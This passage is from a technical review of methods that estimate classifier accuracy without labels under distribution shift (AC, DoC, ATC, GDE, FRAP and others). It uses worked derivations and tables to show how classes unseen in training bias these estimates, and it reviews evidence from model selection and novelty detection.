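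DoC did well under both shifts, but Moreo acknowledges that it may have had an advantage in the label-shift tests. Its regression needs practice datasets, and for those tests he built them by varying the class proportions, just as in the test sets. A user who did not know which kind of shift to expect could not prepare DoC in the same way.

Quantifiers have the same weakness. González and colleagues found that many quantifiers that handle label shift do not necessarily handle other shifts, and that none handled every type they simulated. Unlabelled data cannot confirm that a shift is label shift, so choosing LEAP requires outside knowledge, such as a reason to think that a disease has become more common without changing how it appears in patients.

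### When labels and features change together

SEES, Chen and colleagues' method for the sparse joint shift described earlier, lets a few features change along with the labels. It gives each source example a weight that may depend on its label and those few features. It fits these weights so that the weighted source inputs resemble the target inputs, then computes accuracy on the weighted source examples.

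Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether a person will test positive for COVID-19. In the source data, 40% of both younger and older people test positive. In the simulated target data, the rate is 50% for the younger group and 80% for the older one, as might happen with a variant that affects older people more. Older positives therefore need a weight of 2 and younger ones a weight of 1.25, but BBSE has to give all positives the same weight. SEES correctly identified age as the shifted feature, although this information was not part of its input.

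The true gap between source and target accuracy was 15.5 points. SEES estimated it at 16.7 points, BBSE at 26.3, and KLIEP, which reweights source examples under covariate shift, at 1.6.

SEES was also tested on real data from different US states or years. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the estimated accuracy gap, in percentage points, for a model built from decision trees. SEES-c is the version for continuous features, and SEES-d is for discrete features.

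| Dataset | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by state | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, by state | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, by year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES-c's error reduction of up to 66%, mentioned earlier, is relative to KLIEP on the insurance data. On the same data, SEES-c reduces error by 19% relative to BBSE, while SEES-d does slightly worse than BBSE. SEES also does slightly worse than BBSE under pure label shift, and its errors tend to grow as more features shift. Its inputs are tables with named features such as age or state. Photographs have no obvious equivalent to these features, because a new camera changes nearly every pixel.

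### An unseen class has no row in the confusion matrix

The following example is a derivation, not an experiment. It uses the earlier classifier, which has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. A class that the source lacks makes up 20% of the target, and the classifier labels 90% of this class positive. The two known classes each make up 40% of the target.

The classifier now labels 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 62% of the target positive. Adjusted classify and count gives a positive share of (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 60%, so LEAP estimates an accuracy of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86%. The true accuracy is 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 68%, because every prediction on the new class is wrong. The table compares the actual counts with LEAP's reconstruction, per 100 target examples.

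| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 36 | 4 |
| Actual negatives | 8 | 32 |
| Actual unseen class | 18 | 2 |
| Positives according to LEAP | 54 | 6 |
| Negatives according to LEAP | 8 | 32 |

The source's confusion matrix has rows only for positives and negatives, so LEAP has to assign the 20 new examples to one or both of those classes. Here it adds all 20 to the positives, because the classifier labels the new class positive as often as it does real positives. It then counts 18 of them as correct. Its estimate of 86% is 18 points above overall accuracy but only 1 point above the known-class accuracy of 85%.

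LEAP would overestimate accuracy even without this coincidence. Its estimate stays between 83% and 86% whatever share of the new class the classifier labels positive, while overall accuracy remains 68%. This accuracy is also well below the 80% minimum that would apply under label shift.

The predicted counts usually don't reveal the problem either. With $n$ known classes, there are $n-1$ independent counts and $n-1$ unknown proportions, so some solution nearly always fits exactly. The problem is visible only when that solution is impossible, for example because it includes a negative proportion.

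The methods' assumptions rule out new classes in the target. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) and *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) require every class to occur in the source, and the latter also requires every class to occur in the target. Popordanoska and colleagues allow classes to be absent from the target but state that it contains no new ones. Filling in a row for a new class would require knowing how often the classifier gives it each label, which can't be measured without examples of that class in the source. Methods that add an unseen class to the model therefore need further assumptions, which a later section covers.

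## How do unseen classes bias each estimator?

AC, DoC and ATC use the confidence of unseen-class examples in the same way as that of any other example, so these examples can raise the accuracy estimate even though the classifier always gets them wrong. The formulas and numerical cases for unseen classes below are derived from the estimators' definitions, not from experiments.

### The extra term

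Let $A$ be known-class accuracy, so that overall accuracy is $(1-\pi)A$. Let $C_K$ and $C_U$ be the mean confidence on known-class and unseen-class target examples, and let $H_K$ and $H_U$ be the shares of each group above ATC's threshold. AC is then $(1-\pi)C_K + \pi C_U$, and ATC has the same form. Subtracting overall accuracy gives the errors:

$$\text{AC} - \text{Acc}_T = (1-\pi)(C_K - A) + \pi C_U$$

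$$\text{ATC} - \text{Acc}_T = (1-\pi)(H_K - A) + \pi H_U$$

The term with $1-\pi$ is the error the method would make on the known classes alone, scaled down because they are only part of the target. The term with $\pi$ comes from the unseen classes and can never be negative. DoC also subtracts the source's overconfidence, $g = \text{AC}_S - \text{Acc}_S$, from all examples alike:

$$\text{DoC} - \text{Acc}_T = (1-\pi)(C_K - A - g) + \pi(C_U - g)$$

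Suppose 20% of a target's images belong to an unseen class. The classifier's accuracy on known classes is 85%, and each method would estimate it exactly if the target held only known classes. The classifier is calibrated on the source, so $g$ is zero. Its mean confidence on the unseen-class images is 60%, and 40% of them score above ATC's threshold. The table shows how many of 1,000 target images the classifier gets right and each method's estimate of that number.

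| | 800 known-class images | 200 unseen-class images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 680 | 0 | 680 (68%) |
| AC and DoC | 680 | 120 | 800 (80%) |
| ATC | 680 | 80 | 760 (76%) |

AC and DoC overestimate accuracy by 12 points and ATC by 8. AC and DoC agree only because the classifier's average confidence on the source equals its accuracy there. If the classifier were 5 points overconfident on the source and on the target's known classes, AC would be 84% and DoC 79%. DoC's correction would remove the error on the known classes and also lower the confidence of each unseen-class image by 5 points.

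ATC does better than AC here, but this isn't guaranteed. If all the unseen images had a confidence of 0.60 and the threshold were 0.55, ATC would count them all as correct and estimate accuracy at 88%.

The estimates fall as the unseen share grows, but more slowly than accuracy does. With the other numbers fixed, each 10-point increase in the unseen share lowers accuracy by 8.5 points, ATC by 4.5 and AC by 2.5. A user who tracks AC over time would therefore see less than a third of the decline in accuracy.

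### The sign flips for known-class accuracy

If the user wants known-class accuracy, the right answer in the worked case is 85%. AC's 80% is then 5 points too low and ATC's 76% is 9 points too low. When a method is right on the known classes, AC's error relative to known-class accuracy is

$$\text{AC} - A = \pi(C_U - A)$$

which is negative whenever the classifier is less confident on unseen images than it is accurate on known ones. The next table changes only the mean confidence on the unseen images.

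| Mean confidence on unseen images | AC | Error against overall accuracy (68%) | Error against known-class accuracy (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74% | +6 | −11 |
| 60% | 80% | +12 | −5 |
| 85% | 85% | +17 | 0 |
| 95% | 87% | +19 | +2 |

When the classifier is less confident on unseen images, AC estimates overall accuracy better but, in the first three rows, estimates known-class accuracy worse. The better method can also depend on which accuracy is being estimated. In the worked case, ATC beats AC on overall accuracy but loses to it on known-class accuracy. A benchmark that kept unseen images in the target but scored the estimates against known-class accuracy would penalise a method for lowering its estimate because those images were unfamiliar.

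### When the errors cancel

AC is exact for overall accuracy if it underestimates accuracy on the known classes by just enough:

$$(1-\pi)(A - C_K) = \pi C_U$$

In the worked case, mean confidence on the known classes would have to be 70%, 15 points below their accuracy, for the average-confidence estimate to be exact. ATC would be exact if 75% of the known-class images were above the threshold.

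An underestimate on the known classes cancels the overestimate from unseen images at only one unseen share. With 70% confidence on known classes and 60% on unseen ones, AC is exact at π = 20%, but 7.5 points too low at 10% and 7.5 points too high at 30%. Underestimates are also less common, since both methods usually overestimated accuracy in the closed-set tests by Rosenfeld and Garg. If a method already overestimates accuracy on the known classes, unseen images make the overestimate larger.

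ATC is exact when as many wrong predictions are above the threshold as right ones are below it, the condition that Garg and colleagues gave. Suppose that the 800 known-class images include 50 of each. The unseen images add 80 wrong predictions above the threshold and cannot add any right ones below it, so ATC overestimates the number of correct predictions by 80. With the same known-class counts, it would be exact only if every unseen image were below the threshold.

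A high source accuracy makes it harder for ATC to count unseen images as errors. With 85% source accuracy, ATC counts an unseen image as an error if its confidence falls among the lowest 15% of source confidences, but with 99% accuracy it must fall among the lowest 1%. ATC is thus a novelty detector that accepts a fixed share of familiar examples, and $H_U$ is the share of unseen examples it accepts by mistake.

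### The lower limit on average confidence

AC has no threshold for rejecting an image. With $k$ classes, every confidence is at least $1/k$, so the average over a target is too. If the skin-lesion classifier received only squamous cell carcinomas, its accuracy would be zero, but AC would still be at least 1/7, or about 14%.

| Number of known classes | Lowest possible AC | Least that a 20% unseen share can add to AC |
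|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10 points |
| 7 | 14.3% | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 points |

The lower limit on confidence is enough to bias the estimate substantially for a classifier with two classes. The limit hardly matters with 1,000 classes, but a network reaches it only if it gives every class equal probability for every image from an unseen class. Theory and experiments cited in the master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) show that networks can instead assign a high probability to one of the known classes when the input is unfamiliar.

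Temperature scaling cannot remove the limit, because raising the temperature moves all the confidences toward $1/k$ but never below it. It may not help ATC either. Garg and colleagues point out that with two classes, temperature scaling keeps the images in the same order of confidence, so ATC's effective threshold doesn't change. The same unseen images would still pass, though with more classes the order can change.

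### Calibration on the source does not cover unseen inputs

The source contains no examples of an unseen class, so two networks could give identical outputs for every source image and different outputs for squamous cell carcinomas. They would have the same calibration error on the source, and the user could not tell them apart using labelled source images. If the first had a mean confidence of 15% on the carcinomas and the second 95%, AC in the worked case would be 71% for the first and 87% for the second.

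Perfect calibration on the target's known classes does not solve the problem. Let $\pi_s$ be the unseen share among target examples with confidence $s$. If the known-class examples are calibrated, then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid c=s) = s\,(1-\pi_s)$$

For example, if 100 known and 100 unseen images have a confidence of 0.6, 60 of the 200 predictions (30%) are right. The classifier is overconfident at every confidence level where unseen images occur and never underconfident, so no gaps cancel out. Its expected calibration error on the target therefore equals AC's error, $\pi C_U$, which is 12 points in the worked case.

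The classifier would have to report zero confidence on images it could recognise as belonging to unseen classes to be calibrated on them, but a softmax over the known classes cannot do this.

### Dispersity: one predicted class or many

Dispersity-based scores depend on which known classes the classifier assigns to images from unseen classes. Deng and colleagues suggest that predictions crowd into a few classes under shift because the target has dominant clusters that don't match the source classes. An unseen class that resembles one known class could produce such a cluster, while predictions for a more varied class, or one that resembles several known classes, could spread across the known classes.

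The table shows both possibilities for the skin-lesion classifier. The known-class images have the same class proportions as the earlier invented source: 70% moles, 15% melanomas, 5% dermatofibromas and 2.5% for each of the other four. The classifier labels all of these images correctly, and its confidence is very close to 1 on every image, including those from unseen classes. Class entropy is again divided by its maximum, and COT uses the source's proportions.

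| Target | True accuracy | Class entropy | Nuclear norm | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unseen images | 100% | 0.54 | 0.79 | 100% |
| 20% unseen, all labelled mole | 80% | 0.46 | 0.75 | 94% |
| 20% unseen, all labelled melanoma | 80% | 0.58 | 0.79 | 83% |
| 20% unseen, spread evenly over the seven labels | 80% | 0.70 | 0.87 | 89% |

Accuracy is 20 points lower in all three rows with unseen images. Class entropy and the nuclear norm fall when the classifier assigns these images to the largest class. Both scores rise when it spreads the images across classes, although a rise normally indicates higher accuracy. When it assigns them to melanoma, a less common class, class entropy rises slightly and the nuclear norm does not change. So when the unseen images are assigned to a single class, the scores can move in different directions depending on how common that class already was among the predictions.

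AC and ATC would both estimate 100% accuracy in every row. COT does better because it treats some of the surplus predictions as errors, but it still overestimates accuracy each time. The known-class images already have the source's proportions, so only the labels predicted for unseen-class images can be surplus. Some of those labels always fit the source's proportions, so COT doesn't count them as errors. If the mix of known classes had also changed, COT could overestimate or underestimate accuracy.

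Less confident predictions would lower the nuclear norm. Suppose the seven known classes were equally common and the classifier labeled every known-class image correctly and with certainty. With 20% of images from unseen classes, the norm would be 0.98 if the classifier gave all the unseen-class images one label with certainty, 1.00 if it spread them evenly across the seven labels with certainty, and 0.91 if it gave each of them equal probabilities for all seven classes. Accuracy would be 80% in every case, so a curve that converts the norm into accuracy would have to map all three scores to 80%, including 1.00, which a perfect classifier would also score.

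### Agreement between networks

Other estimators, such as GDE, the two-copy baseline described earlier, compare the predictions of several networks. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate between the copies was close to the error rate of a single copy. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights, the disagreement rate averaged 30.7% and the error rate averaged 33.7%.

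The explanation assumes that the ensemble of all networks the training procedure could produce is calibrated. Suppose 80% of these networks label an image a mole and 20% label it a melanoma. Two networks drawn at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the images with this split are moles and 20% are melanomas. A random network is wrong on 20% of the moles and 80% of the melanomas, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 32%. The disagreement rate equals the error rate for every other split too, and therefore for the target as a whole.

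As with AC, the calibration has to hold on the target. Kirsch and Gal (2022) call the argument circular in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, because checking this calibration requires the labels that the method is meant to replace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as disagreement grew. Calibration was even worse on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration measures do not explain.

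Closed-set tests of GDE under shift have had mixed results. On PACS, which shows seven classes in four styles, Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement roughly matched the error of pretrained networks for all but three pairs of source and target styles. On Living-17, Garg and colleagues measured a mean estimation error for GDE of 9.9 points on targets with the training subpopulations and 23.5 on targets with new subpopulations.

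The required calibration is impossible when the target contains unseen classes. It would make each known class's average share of the networks' votes equal that class's share of the target, but the vote shares sum to one and the known classes make up only $1-\pi$ of the target. Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected gap between disagreement and error is at most the class-aggregated calibration error. That calibration error is at least $\pi$ for the same reason, so their theorem can no longer guarantee a gap smaller than the unseen classes' share of the target.

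The actual gap depends on how often the networks choose the same wrong class. If a share $v_j$ of the networks gives an image label $j$, two random networks agree on it with probability

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}$$

The accuracy estimate based on disagreement between two networks has the same lower limit as AC's when averaged over training runs, although a particular pair could disagree more. Jiang and colleagues discuss an idealised "hard" image, for which each network picks a label at random. With seven known classes, if the image belongs to one of them, each network is wrong with probability 6/7 and two networks disagree with the same probability, so the estimate is right. If the image belongs to an unseen class, the networks still disagree with probability 6/7, but both are certain to be wrong.

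Suppose that in the worked case the networks agree on 85% of the known-class images, which is the correct figure. The estimate for the whole target then depends on their votes on the unseen images:

| Votes on each unseen image | Chance that two networks agree | Estimated accuracy (truth 68%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every network chooses melanoma | 100% | 88% |
| 60% choose melanoma, the rest spread evenly over six classes | 39% | 76% |
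| Votes spread evenly over seven classes | 14% | 71% |

GDE therefore works best when the networks make different predictions on unseen classes, and it fails badly if training leads them all to the same prediction.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, point out that a second model can repeat the first model's mistakes, which leads to an overestimate of accuracy. Their method is designed to make this less likely. Training a better second model may help with a rainy version of a familiar scene, but not with an object that never appeared in training, which even a better model may be unable to classify correctly. For such inputs, they rely on an ensemble whose members give different wrong answers.

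Their procedure marks a target image as an error if the ensemble's majority vote differs from the classifier's label. It then trains a new ensemble on the source data plus the marked images, provisionally labeled by majority vote, and repeats the process. The estimated accuracy is the share of images left unmarked at the end. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, the version whose networks start from different random weights had a mean error of 1.5 points, compared with 38.8 for AC. That result covers ten pairs of training and test sets with different class proportions, and they report no separate result for unseen classes.

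This procedure could in principle avoid the $1/k$ limit, because the later ensembles learn to disagree with the classifier on marked images instead of voting independently. But the first ensemble must already disagree with the classifier on some images. If all its networks label every carcinoma as melanoma, as the classifier does, the procedure marks none of the carcinomas.

### FRAP: a second opinion from the same list

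FRAP, short for Fused Reference Alignment Prediction, takes its second opinion from a model with much broader training. Li and colleagues, who developed it, use CLIP or SigLIP, two models trained to match images with text. Such a model can act as a classifier if it compares an image with the name of each class. FRAP uses the classifier's own $k$ classes for this and assumes that the target has the same ones. It works as follows:

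1. Compute the classifier's probabilities $p_b$ and the second model's similarity scores for every target image.
2. Turn the similarity scores into probabilities $p_r$ with a softmax. Their raw values give nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so FRAP fits a temperature that brings $p_r$ as close as possible to $p_b$ over the unlabelled target. The measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
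3. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, weighting each model by its confidence: $\hat p = \alpha p_b + (1-\alpha)p_r$, where $\alpha$ is the classifier's confidence divided by the sum of both confidences.
4. Score the image by how well the classifier matches this average, $s = \sum_j p_b(j)\,\hat p(j)$.
5. Fit a threshold for this score on labelled source data, as ATC does for confidence, and take the share of target images below it as the estimated error rate.

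Li and colleagues compared FRAP with nine other estimators on 18 groups of closed-set targets. The table shows mean estimation errors in percentage points, with averages for two subsets of the groups. The last row shows a simple alternative that treats CLIP's predicted labels as correct.

| Method | All 18 groups | Four CIFAR groups | Four groups with new BREEDS subpopulations |
|---|---|---|---|
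| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| COTT | 6.72 | 12.0 | 6.3 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 | 10.8 | 8.2 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 8.48 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| AC | 12.30 | 15.0 | 20.2 |
| GDE | 14.87 | 11.1 | 18.4 |
| CLIP's labels taken as the truth | 10.32 | 8.5 | 2.8 |

FRAP with CLIP has the lowest average error of the estimators, but its lead over COTT is 0.19 points and comes entirely from the CIFAR groups. On the other 14 groups, COTT's error averages 5.2 points and FRAP's 6.9. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, FRAP does better with a fixed temperature than with a fitted one, and its average error of 5.65 points is the lowest in the paper. When Li and colleagues replaced the second model with random probabilities, the average error was 8.10 points, slightly below ATC's. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore comes from the classifier's own probabilities and the threshold.

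CLIP helps most clearly with new subpopulations, where treating its labels as the truth gives an error of 2.8 points. A Dalmatian is still a dog, so the correct answer is on the list of possible labels, and CLIP's broader training helps to find it. For an unseen class, no label on the list is correct. CLIP may well be able to match a picture to the words "squamous cell carcinoma", but FRAP's list does not include those words.

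Li and colleagues base the FRAP score on the fact that accuracy is roughly the average of $\sum_j p_b(j)\,p^*(j)$, where $p^*$ is the true label distribution, and use $\hat p$ in place of $p^*$. For an unseen-class image, the true probabilities of all $k$ known classes are zero, but the entries of $\hat p$ still sum to one. The score is therefore always positive, and FRAP counts the image as an error only if the score is below the threshold. FRAP's bias has the same form as ATC's, with $H_U$ now the share of unseen-class images whose FRAP score reaches the threshold.

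Three invented cases show when an image from an unseen class would pass a threshold of 0.45. In each case, the classifier has only three classes (melanoma, mole and dermatofibroma) and the image shows a carcinoma.

| Classifier's probabilities | CLIP's probabilities | FRAP score | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.51 | correct |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.42 | error |
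| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.64 | correct |

In the top row, both models predict melanoma, perhaps because it is the most similar class on the list, and FRAP treats their agreement as evidence that the classifier is correct. In the middle row, CLIP predicts mole and FRAP detects the error. In the bottom row, CLIP disagrees just as strongly, but the classifier's confidence is high enough to dominate both the average and the score. FRAP can therefore miss an error on an image from an unseen class when both models make the same mistake or when the classifier is very confident in its wrong prediction.

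Unseen images can also change how FRAP treats the known ones, which does not happen with AC or ATC. Step 2 fits a single temperature to the whole target. A lower temperature brings the two models' probabilities closer together if both confidently give the unseen images the same label, while a higher one does so if they confidently choose different labels. The fitted temperature applies to every image, so known-class images near the threshold can move across it even though neither model's raw outputs for them have changed.

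## What has been measured on unseen classes?

No published study appears to have run AC, DoC or ATC on a target with unseen classes and reported the estimation error. Recent work on performance estimation uses a fixed set of classes, though a paper on another subject may include such a result.

In November 2026, Zang and colleagues defined their radar detector over $K$ classes, one for background clutter and the others for types of target. A new type of aircraft would be an unseen class for this detector. Zang and colleagues note that AC and ATC assume covariate shift.

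The 2026 skin-lesion study by Li and colleagues covers 6,572 test settings across six tasks, most of which involve changes in how the images were acquired. Li and colleagues advise users to check that the source and target have comparable disease patterns, and a clinic with squamous cell carcinomas would not meet that condition. For severe shifts, they recommend a small labelled sample. They also built several scores from novelty detection into their estimator, and on familiar classes an ensemble of such methods cut the mean error in estimated accuracy from 4.86 points to 3.09. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) request labels when their estimate becomes too uncertain, and they tested this on gradual shifts.

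Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they also intended their ensembles to expose errors on unseen objects. Their theory requires ensemble members to disagree at a minimum level on errors that the procedure has not yet caught. In six closed-set pairs of digit or office-object datasets, this minimum ranged from 8.8% to 26.5%. They did not measure it on unseen objects, where the method relies on it most.

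The remaining evidence comes from neighbouring problems:

| Evidence | Classes in the target | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free model selection | Some source classes absent | Accuracy lost by choosing a model without labels |
| Novelty detection | Unseen classes present | How well a score separates unseen classes from known ones |
| Vision-language models with a fixed list | True class removed from the list | Predictions when every available answer is wrong |

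### Choosing a model without labels

Domain adaptation trains a classifier on both labelled source data and unlabelled target data. In partial adaptation, the target lacks some of the source's classes, as at Clinic B. In open-set adaptation, the target has unseen classes, as at Clinic C. Universal adaptation allows either or both. A developer usually trains many candidate models with different settings and has to choose one without target labels, using a selection score. The less accuracy this loses compared with choosing by labels, the better the score ranks the candidates.

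One common score is the mean entropy of a model's predictions, and the model with the lowest value is chosen. This score is similar to AC, since both favour the model with the most confident predictions.

*A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* (Salvador, Fatras and colleagues, 2022) tested seven training methods with seven ways of choosing a model. Four of these ways used no target labels: source accuracy, entropy, deep embedded validation (DEV) and soft neighbourhood density (SND). The other three used target labels: one per class, 100 chosen at random, or all of them. DEV estimates target error from source examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the target.

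The evaluation used two image collections. Office-Home has 65 classes of household and office objects in four styles, and its partial target keeps 25 of those classes. VisDA has 12 classes, with computer-generated images as the source and real images of six of the classes as the target. Choosing a model without labels lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while the published gains from partial adaptation were at most about 15 points on average. Only one of the 49 combinations of training method and selection strategy gave consistent results on both collections.

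The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the score used to choose the model. For the BA3US method on VisDA, average accuracy was 67.7% when the model was chosen using labels, 65.6% with the best label-free score and 51.1% with the worst. Across the study, choosing with 100 random target labels lowered accuracy by only about one point. Accuracy measured on 100 random labels has a standard deviation of up to 5 points, but it is unbiased whatever classes the target contains.

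Some models chosen without labels were far less accurate than the averages suggest. The next table gives accuracy on VisDA's partial target for models chosen by entropy and SND, with and without a heuristic that Salvador and colleagues added.

| Training method | Entropy | Entropy with heuristic | SND | SND with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3US | 39.1% | 67.5% | 1.1% | 38.8% |
| JUMBOT | 35.9% | 47.2% | 12.0% | 66.4% |
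| MPOT | 75.0% | 75.0% | 36.1% | 85.4% |
| SAFN | 52.8% | 52.8% | 0.8% | 52.8% |

An accuracy of about 1% is remarkably low for a target with six classes, because always predicting the same one of the six would normally do better. The chosen models probably assigned most images to the six classes absent from the target.

The definition of SND explains how that could happen. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *Tune it the Right Way*, reason that a good model places target images of the same class close together. They compute the similarity $S_{ij}$ between the softmax vectors of images $i$ and $j$, scaled to unit length, and turn each image's similarities into weights:

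$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{l\neq i} e^{S_{il}/\tau}}, \qquad \text{SND} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, only near neighbours get much weight. The entropy of the weights is high when an image has many near neighbours, and the model with the highest SND is selected. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 images perfectly into ten tight groups of 100. Each image has 99 equally close neighbours, so SND is ln 99, or 4.6. If another model gives all 1,000 images the same output, its SND is ln 999, or 6.9, so it is selected over the perfect model even though it is useless. Saito and colleagues acknowledge this failure. Checking the loss on the source can catch an untrained model, but they found other collapsed models hard to detect with any score.

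SND did well in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. These experiments compared four scores on closed-set and partial adaptation, with each score's results averaged over four training methods. The table shows target accuracy, with the drop from the best available model in brackets.

| How the model was chosen | Closed-set | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 71.1% (4.4) | 62.7% (4.6) |
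| DEV | 71.6% (3.9) | 60.5% (6.8) |
| Entropy | 71.9% (3.6) | 60.1% (7.2) |
| SND | 74.3% (1.2) | 66.0% (1.3) |
| Best available model | 75.5% | 67.3% |

The loss from choosing by entropy doubles in the partial setting, though the two columns do not cover the same pairs of datasets. Two pairs, photographs to art and art to product images, appear in both. For a training method called MCC, choosing by entropy lost 2.6 and 4.1 points on these pairs when the classes matched, and 18.2 and 17.7 points when 40 classes were absent. For another method, CDAN, the losses fell from 9.4 to 4.1 points and from 4.7 to 3.7, so absent classes do not always increase the loss from entropy.

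The clearest failure involved DANN, which trains a network to make source and target features indistinguishable. If the target lacks some classes, this training can move the features of target images towards those of the absent classes, so that the network classifies the images confidently but wrongly. In adaptation from photographs to art, selecting by entropy gave a DANN model with 35.1% accuracy, while selecting by SND gave one with 70.8%.

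These experiments show that a confidence-based score can rank models badly when classes are absent. They did not measure estimation error, so a 30-point loss in selection does not mean that AC would be off by 30 points. The candidate models had also trained on the target, often with objectives that change their confidence there. A classifier that had not trained on the target might be less prone to this failure.

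Neither study tested unseen classes, and Saito and colleagues leave open-set adaptation to future work. Unseen images wouldn't change the ranking of the candidates if they added the same amount to each one's average confidence (AC), but otherwise they could reverse it. Suppose 20% of the target images belong to unseen classes, and two models that are calibrated on the known classes have accuracies of 85% and 80% on those classes. If their mean confidences on the unseen images are 50% and 90%, their AC scores are 78% and 82%. Choosing the model with the higher AC would then lose 4 points of overall accuracy.

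### What detection metrics measure

Research on novelty detection uses unseen classes. In open-set recognition, a model either names a known class or answers "unknown". *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the model answers "unknown" when a score falls below a threshold. The score is often the softmax confidence, so these tests are relevant to the quantities in the bias formulas, which are the mean confidence on unseen images ($C_U$) and the share of those images above ATC's threshold ($H_U$).

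Three metrics are common. AUROC, defined earlier, needs no threshold. The false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, is the share of unseen-class images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images. The open-set classification rate (OSCR), which *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) proposed, plots the share of unseen-class images accepted against the share of known-class images both accepted and correctly classified. If the threshold accepts every image, the second share equals known-class accuracy, as *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) notes.

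OSCR measures most of what an accuracy estimate needs, but it omits one count. In an example target of 1,000 images, 200 belong to unseen classes, and the classifier gets 680 of the 800 known-class images right. The next table shows how many images lie above and below ATC's threshold.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, classified correctly | 660 | 20 |
| Known class, classified wrongly | 20 | 100 |
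| Unseen class | 80 | 120 |

At this threshold, the OSCR rates are 40% for unseen images accepted and 82.5% for known-class images accepted and classified correctly (660 of 800). ATC counts every accepted image as correct, including 80 unseen images and 20 misclassified known-class images, so it estimates 760 correct predictions, or 76% accuracy. The classifier actually makes 680 correct predictions, or 68%.

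Some tests in this literature define accuracy differently, treating "unknown" as an additional class so that rejecting an unseen image counts as correct. By that measure, the system in the table, which can abstain, gets 660 + 120 = 780 images right, or 78%.

### Why a false-positive rate cannot go straight into ATC

FPR95 generally can't be used as $H_U$ because it is measured at a different threshold. Garg and colleagues' ATC threshold depends on the source accuracy, and it matches the FPR95 threshold only when that accuracy is 95%. The next table uses one invented detector and assumes that the target's known-class images have the same confidences as the source's. The last column shows how much the unseen images add to ATC's accuracy estimate if they make up 20% of the target.

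| Source accuracy, and share of known images accepted | Share of unseen images accepted ($H_U$) | Added to ATC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 3 points |
| 85% | 35% | 7 points |
| 95% | 60% | 12 points |
| 99% | 80% | 16 points |

This detector's FPR95 is 60%. For a classifier with 85% source accuracy, using that figure would give an added amount of 12 points instead of the actual 7. If both thresholds apply to the same score, FPR95 is still an upper bound on $H_U$ when source accuracy is below 95% and a lower bound when it is above.

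AUROC is less informative because ATC can accept very different shares of unseen images for two detectors with the same AUROC. Suppose detector A scores 20% of unseen images above every known image and the rest below. Detector B scores 80% of known images above every unseen image and the rest below. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. With a source accuracy of 75%, ATC would accept 20% of unseen images under A and none under B. At 85%, it would accept 20% under A and all of them under B.

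AC needs the mean confidence itself, which neither metric reveals, because both depend only on the order of the scores.

Many detectors don't use softmax confidence. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) tests detectors based on the largest logit and on energy, a smoothed version of it. Both scores can differ between images that have the same softmax confidence. With two classes, logits of 10 and 8 give a confidence of 0.88, and so do logits of 4 and 2, because softmax depends only on the difference. A detector based on the largest logit could accept the first image and reject the second, while AC, DoC and ATC would treat them alike. A good result for such a detector therefore does not show that confidence is low on unseen classes.

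In closed-set tests, Chen and colleagues flagged every target example whose confidence fell below ATC's threshold as an error. They scored the flags with F1, which is 1 if the flags match the errors exactly. For ordinary networks, the average F1 ranged from 0.28 on Office-31, a set of office objects, to 0.69 on iWildCam. So ATC's threshold can be poor at picking out individual errors even where its total is right.

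### How often detectors accept unseen classes

Detection rates vary widely between unseen classes. *From Flows to Functions* (2025) tested a classifier that identifies internet-connected devices, such as cameras, from their network traffic. The classifier scores how similar a device's traffic is to the stored profiles of known devices, and its threshold is based on similarities typical of the training period. The researchers then added traffic from 22 unseen device types.

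| How often the classifier rejected the traffic | Unseen device types |
|---|---|
| More than 99% of the time | 10 |
| More than 50% of the time | 3 |
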